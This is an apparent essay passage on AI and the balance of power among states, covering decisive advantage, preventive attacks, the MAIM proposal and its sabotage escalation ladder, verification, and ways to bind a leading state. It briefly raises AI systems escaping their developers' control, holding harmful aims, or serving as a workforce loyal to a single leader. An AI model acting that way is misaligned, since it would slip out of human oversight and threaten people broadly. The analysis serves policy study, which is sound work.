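A state with a decisive strategic advantage can win without allies, which removes both self-interested reasons for sparing a rival. When A had 48 units of power, B had 47 and C had 5, C survived because whichever of A or B took its last units could then have destroyed the other. Suppose instead that AI has raised A's power to 70 units, while B has 20 and C has 10. If A attacks C, B can come to C's aid, as Wagner would expect, but the two have only 30 units between them. Kaplan's reason also fails, because A will not need C's help against B later.

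However, a lasting advantage removes one reason for destroying a rival. Winners often want to finish off a defeated state because they expect it to recover, and a state that can never catch up is much less of a threat. By this reasoning, which is inferred from Powell's work on commitment problems, the most dangerous advantage may be one that is decisive now but likely to fade, because the leader can eliminate its rivals and has a reason to do so soon. The winners Ikenberry describes also expected their lead to fade and limited their own power in response, but they needed the consent of weaker states.

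### Values and domestic limits

Rome's treatment of Carthage shows how little protection a loser has when the winner needs nothing from it. The peace of 201 BCE left Carthage independent but took all but ten of its warships and forbade it to go to war without Rome's permission. Over the next few decades Rome defeated Macedon and the Seleucid Empire, the powers that might have made Carthage useful as an ally or dangerous as an enemy. In 149 BCE the Carthaginians surrendered their weapons, hoping to avoid another war. The Romans then ordered them to abandon their city, and when they refused, besieged it and destroyed it in 146 BCE. By then, half a century after the peace, different men were leading Rome.

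Domestic opposition can also restrain a winner. A government that wants to conquer the world normally needs soldiers who will fight and taxpayers who will pay. AI could weaken this limit by doing the work of people who might otherwise refuse. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon cited a warning from Tom Davidson and two co-authors that a head of state or the leader of an AI project might command an AI workforce loyal to that one person. Other countries would then have to trust an individual instead of a government with some internal checks.

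### The motive to act first

Rivals can respond to an advantage before it exists. If they expect the leader to become able to destroy them, they face the commitment problem that Powell described and may prefer to attack while they still can.

How strong this motive is depends partly on how suddenly AI improves. Pruet and colleagues considered two nations, one of which is permanently behind. The leader can race ahead or agree to preserve "rough parity", and the follower can attack the leader's AI projects or wait. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the follower loses more by attacking than by waiting. If they arrive abruptly and give the leader a decisive advantage, attacking may be the lesser danger. A follower that believes it has time to respond is less likely to strike. (Pruet and colleagues evidently meant something looser than rough parity in Kaplan's system. Between only two states,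 neither is stronger than "all the others combined" only if they are exactly equal.)

*Demonstrating Restraint* lists three things that a follower may doubt: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader will get one, and that the leader would use it to threaten the follower's survival. If the follower gives each a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance of all three is 12.5%. If an attack would certainly stop the leader but carried a 10% risk of a war just as ruinous as that outcome, the follower would do better to attack. The leader could prevent an attack without removing all suspicion, because persuading the follower that the third chance was only 20% would lower the total to 5%, and the follower would then do better to wait.

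Governments have considered such preventive attacks before. In the early 1960s, American officials discussed crippling China's nuclear programme but did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

A leading state may also attack first to keep its lead. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examined three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It found that the absolute probability of war was low, but suggested that states were relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The American nuclear monopoly is a partial counterexample, because the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it.

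### Sabotage as a form of balancing

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed that the great powers prevent one another from gaining such an advantage by threatening to sabotage any project that might produce it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They were mainly concerned about superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Rivals would have reason to stop a state from building it because the state might use it to dominate them, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone.

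They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They described a ladder of measures that a rival could take against a dangerous project:

1. Spy on the developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covertly damage training, for example by tampering with data or making chips fail more often.
3. Openly attack data centres or their power plants through computer networks.
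4. Bomb the data centres or power plants.
5. Attack many data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors thought that the great powers were already in this position, whether or not they recognised it. A state could try to protect its project by building its data centre underground, but construction might take three to five times as long, and rivals could interfere before it was finished. Spies and hackers might still get in afterwards.

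MAIM is a form of balancing, since each state opposes any other that moves toward predominance, as Kaplan's rule 4 requires. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, describes threats of sabotage as an effort to maintain "some balance of power". But sabotage does not require a coalition. A state with a tenth of the leader's power might still be able to disable the leader's largest data centre, so even a leader with more than half of all power might not be safe from interference. MAIM therefore resembles Kaplan's unit veto system, except that each state can stop an AI project rather than destroy a country.

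The number of rivals matters differently here, because adding members to the system makes domination harder but may cause more fighting. If each rival has an independent 30% chance of disabling a project, the project has a 70% chance of surviving one rival but only a 24% chance of surviving four. More rivals also make mistaken attacks more likely. If each has an independent 5% chance every year of attacking a harmless project, the chance of at least one such attack in a year is about 19% with four rivals.

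### What each side would have to see

States would have to distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial AI, which may run on the same kinds of chips. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that states begin with espionage and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. An AI system might examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it complied with agreed limits, which would keep commercial and military secrets from human inspectors. Each side would also need to know how the other would respond to a violation, because it might otherwise mistake a limited cyber attack for the start of a war.

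Critics doubt that states could see enough of their rivals' AI development, which is the main objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Pruet and colleagues separately warned that a small data centre might produce important advances that an adversary could not detect from outside. A better training method leaves no visible trace, unlike a large construction site. If the decisive step were such a method, counting chips and watching power stations could give a false sense of security.

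Timing is a related difficulty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting superintelligence development, pointed out in *Refining MAIM* that the scheme assumes states can detect progress early enough to intervene. If the warning signs appear only a month before a project succeeds and governments need three months to agree on a response, the threat is useless. Once a developer has finished a model, it can store copies in many places, so destroying the original data centre may not remove the capability.

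A threshold for attack is also hard to set. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, noted that a rival may safely approach a precise red line, whereas a vague threat might have kept it further away. But if the threshold is vague, a government may not know which project would provoke an attack. AI developers also improve their systems in many small steps, none of which may seem worth a war.

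Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped that covert sabotage would limit escalation, because training runs are unpredictable enough to hide the cause of a failure. But a developer that blames a faulty chip will repair it and continue, so an attack it does not recognise may delay the project without deterring anyone. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. An open attack sends a clearer warning but is more likely to provoke retaliation.

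Critics also question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction discourages an attack by threatening retaliation. Under MAIM, a state sabotages its rival first, to stop it from gaining an advantage, and the rival may then retaliate. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues called the threat "unilateral and coercive". The reply in AI Frontiers was that the state seeking complete dominance is the aggressor and that norms adapt to strategic realities. That may answer the moral objection, but a government still would not know whether its rival would accept the loss of a data centre without striking back.

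### Why preventive war may be unlikely

Fearon thought the case for a preventive attack was weak, because a lead in AI would not make it safe to invade a nuclear state. He argued that war before nuclear weapons resembled a wrestling match, which the bigger and stronger side usually won. War between nuclear powers resembles an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the issue, and it will usually care more about its own survival than the stronger state does. The United States, for example, is far stronger than North Korea economically and militarily, but it still cannot safely overthrow North Korea's government.

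If so, a nuclear-armed follower has less to fear from a leader and less reason to attack it. This holds only if the follower believes its weapons would survive. Mueller stressed that governments act on what they expect AI to do, which may differ greatly from what it can do. A government could therefore still strike because it mistakenly believes an enemy is about to neutralise its missiles.

Mueller also gave reasons why China in particular might not attack American AI projects. Its leaders might prefer to let American companies pay for the discoveries, steal or copy the results, and put them to use faster. An attack would then destroy research they hoped to obtain. They might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company. More generally, a country with a motive to attack will start a war only if it also believes that the attack will work and that it can bear the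 consequences.

States without nuclear weapons, such as Germany and Japan, could rely on Fearon's auction only if a nuclear ally was willing to bid for them.

### What readmission would require

A defeated AI power might keep its territory and government but still lose the ability to influence the balance of power. The following account of how it could return is inferred from the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945 and from what AI development needs.

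| Loss | How it might be reversed | What happens during exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Access to foreign models | The winner restores access, perhaps within days | The loser has to work with older or weaker systems |
| Chips | The loser buys or makes new ones | Its remaining chips fall behind newer designs |
| Data centres and power supplies | The loser rebuilds them over several years | Other states expand theirs |
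| Researchers | Some return, if conditions improve | Those who leave strengthen other countries |
| AI that speeds up research | The loser copies or redevelops it | Every advance helps the others make the next one |

The physical losses are serious but limited, since a state that loses half its data centres can in principle rebuild them. Lost progress is harder to recover, because the other powers keep advancing and may use each generation of AI to develop the next. Judging by Gan's model of a follower catching up, access to the leader's discoveries and enough computing power could shorten the recovery considerably. A winner that withheld both could make the loser's exclusion almost permanent without destroying anything else.

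Suppose that five states have 25, 21, 20, 18 and 16 units of power, and that the weakest loses a war. If the others' power doubles every year while the loser's stays the same, the loser's power relative to theirs falls to 8 units after one year, 4 after two and 2 after three. At first the loser is essential in the formal sense, because the states with 21 and 20 can outweigh those with 25 and 18 only with its help. After three years its help would only make the two sides equal (41 + 2 against 43), and no other coalition would need it. If power doubled every three months, the loser would stop being essential after nine months.

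France found allies among its former enemies within nine months, but Germany waited seven years for its seat on the League's council. If the other states' power doubled every year relative to an excluded state's, seven years of exclusion would reduce that state's relative power to 1/128 of what it had been. Faster progress therefore leaves less time for readmission to preserve the balance.

For the loser to act independently, the winner would have to let it have chips that no rival could disable, train its own models and control its own military networks. If the loser only rented AI from the winner, it could recover economically, but the winner could cut off the service if the loser joined a coalition against it. West Germany was in a similar position after 1955.

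A winner would have good reason to refuse, because those things would let the loser prepare for another war. In 1814 and 1815, the victors limited this danger by staying allied against France while they readmitted it. The AI equivalent might be a cap on the loser's computing power, high enough for the loser to be a useful partner but low enough for the others to contain it. This would require several powers still able to contain a state, and someone who wanted the loser's help, as Austria and Britain wanted France's. A lone winner with a decisive advantage would not need that help.

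### Binding a leader in advance

A state with a decisive advantage may have little reason to show restraint, so limits on its choices should be set before it gains that advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Two problems make such promises hard to believe.

One problem, which the paper calls the power-shift problem, is that a penalty that seems heavy now may be trivial to a state that AI has made much richer and stronger. An American president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty and expect to lose credibility by breaking the promise. But voters might not punish a president for betraying a foreign adversary, and other states can punish a broken promise only if they still have some power afterwards. An aggressive government could therefore make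 the same promise as a peaceful one, then break it once the penalty no longer mattered.

The type-shift problem is that intentions can change. The officials who made the promise may leave office, or the prospect of overwhelming power may change what they want. Even if an adversary believes the current government, it has no evidence about what a later one will do. Carthage faced this danger half a century after its treaty.

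The paper therefore distinguishes signals of good intentions from what it calls foreclosure guarantees, measures that would make an attack on another state's survival difficult or impossible. It lists changes to the rules governing AI models' behaviour, to hardware and to war powers, along with more speculative measures such as escrow and systems that degrade automatically. It concludes that credible restraint would be difficult if rivals were certain the United States was about to gain these capabilities, but more feasible if they were uncertain, or if they expected the advantage to be temporary and so needed the promise to hold only until they caught up.

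Sharing the benefits of AI could give followers something to lose by attacking. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagined that the stand-off created by sabotage threats might end with several states supervising the slow development of superintelligence and negotiating shares of the gains. But a state can receive a share of the income without getting a share of the power, and if the leader keeps control of the system, it can stop paying once the other states are too weak to object.

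A joint project would address this by giving several states control from the start. Hendrycks and his co-authors compared one version, an international consortium, to the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal to place atomic energy under an international authority. The United States would have kept its bombs until controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first. Each feared giving up its protection before the other had given up anything. An AI consortium would face the same dispute over timing if one member began with a large lead.

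States could instead keep separate projects and verify limits on them. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed checking how developers use large blocks of computing power. A chip can perform only so many calculations per second, so inspectors could compare the number a country's chips could have performed with the number its developers reported, and try to reduce the unexplained difference to an acceptable level. He suggested making access to new chips depend on compliance, with remote deactivation as a possible penalty.

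Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in the same collection that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are so closely connected that inspectors would have to examine a country's economic and military secrets to tell them apart. They proposed that leading states and companies form a cartel and set standards that would make military AI recognisable, for example through distinct hardware. That might make agreements between the leaders easier to check, but states outside the cartel could end up further from parity than before.

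| Proposal | What followers would gain | How the leader could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises | Some evidence of the leader's intentions | Break them once the penalty no longer matters |
| Shared benefits | Income or access to AI services | Stop sharing |
| Joint project | Some control over development | Take over the project or build another in secret |
| Verified limits | Warning, and a chance to respond | Hide chips or make progress that inspectors cannot see |

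Other writers place less weight on controlling the leader. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argued in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should prepare to avoid disaster however the race develops, partly by making its AI industry more resilient and learning to counter adversaries' new weapons. If several countries did this, each would have less reason to strike first. But resilience would protect a leader's project from sabotage as well as protecting followers.

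States may find it easier to agree if they fear the technology as well as one another. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) modelled the race as a series of games and found that shared dangers, such as misuse or AI systems with harmful aims, could create conditions for cooperation. These dangers give the leading state a reason to accept limits even if it does not need allies, although that reason weakens if the state comes to believe it can control its own systems.

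Limits that prevent any state from getting far ahead avoid much of the commitment problem, because the leader never gains enough power to ignore them. Hendrycks and his co-authors mentioned joint off-switches, which would let several states shut down a project together. If any one of five members could use the switch, each could protect itself but also block projects that threatened nobody. If three votes were enough, three members could shut down the other two's projects and keep their own running, much as three of five nearly equal members eliminate the other two in Acemoglu and colleagues' model.
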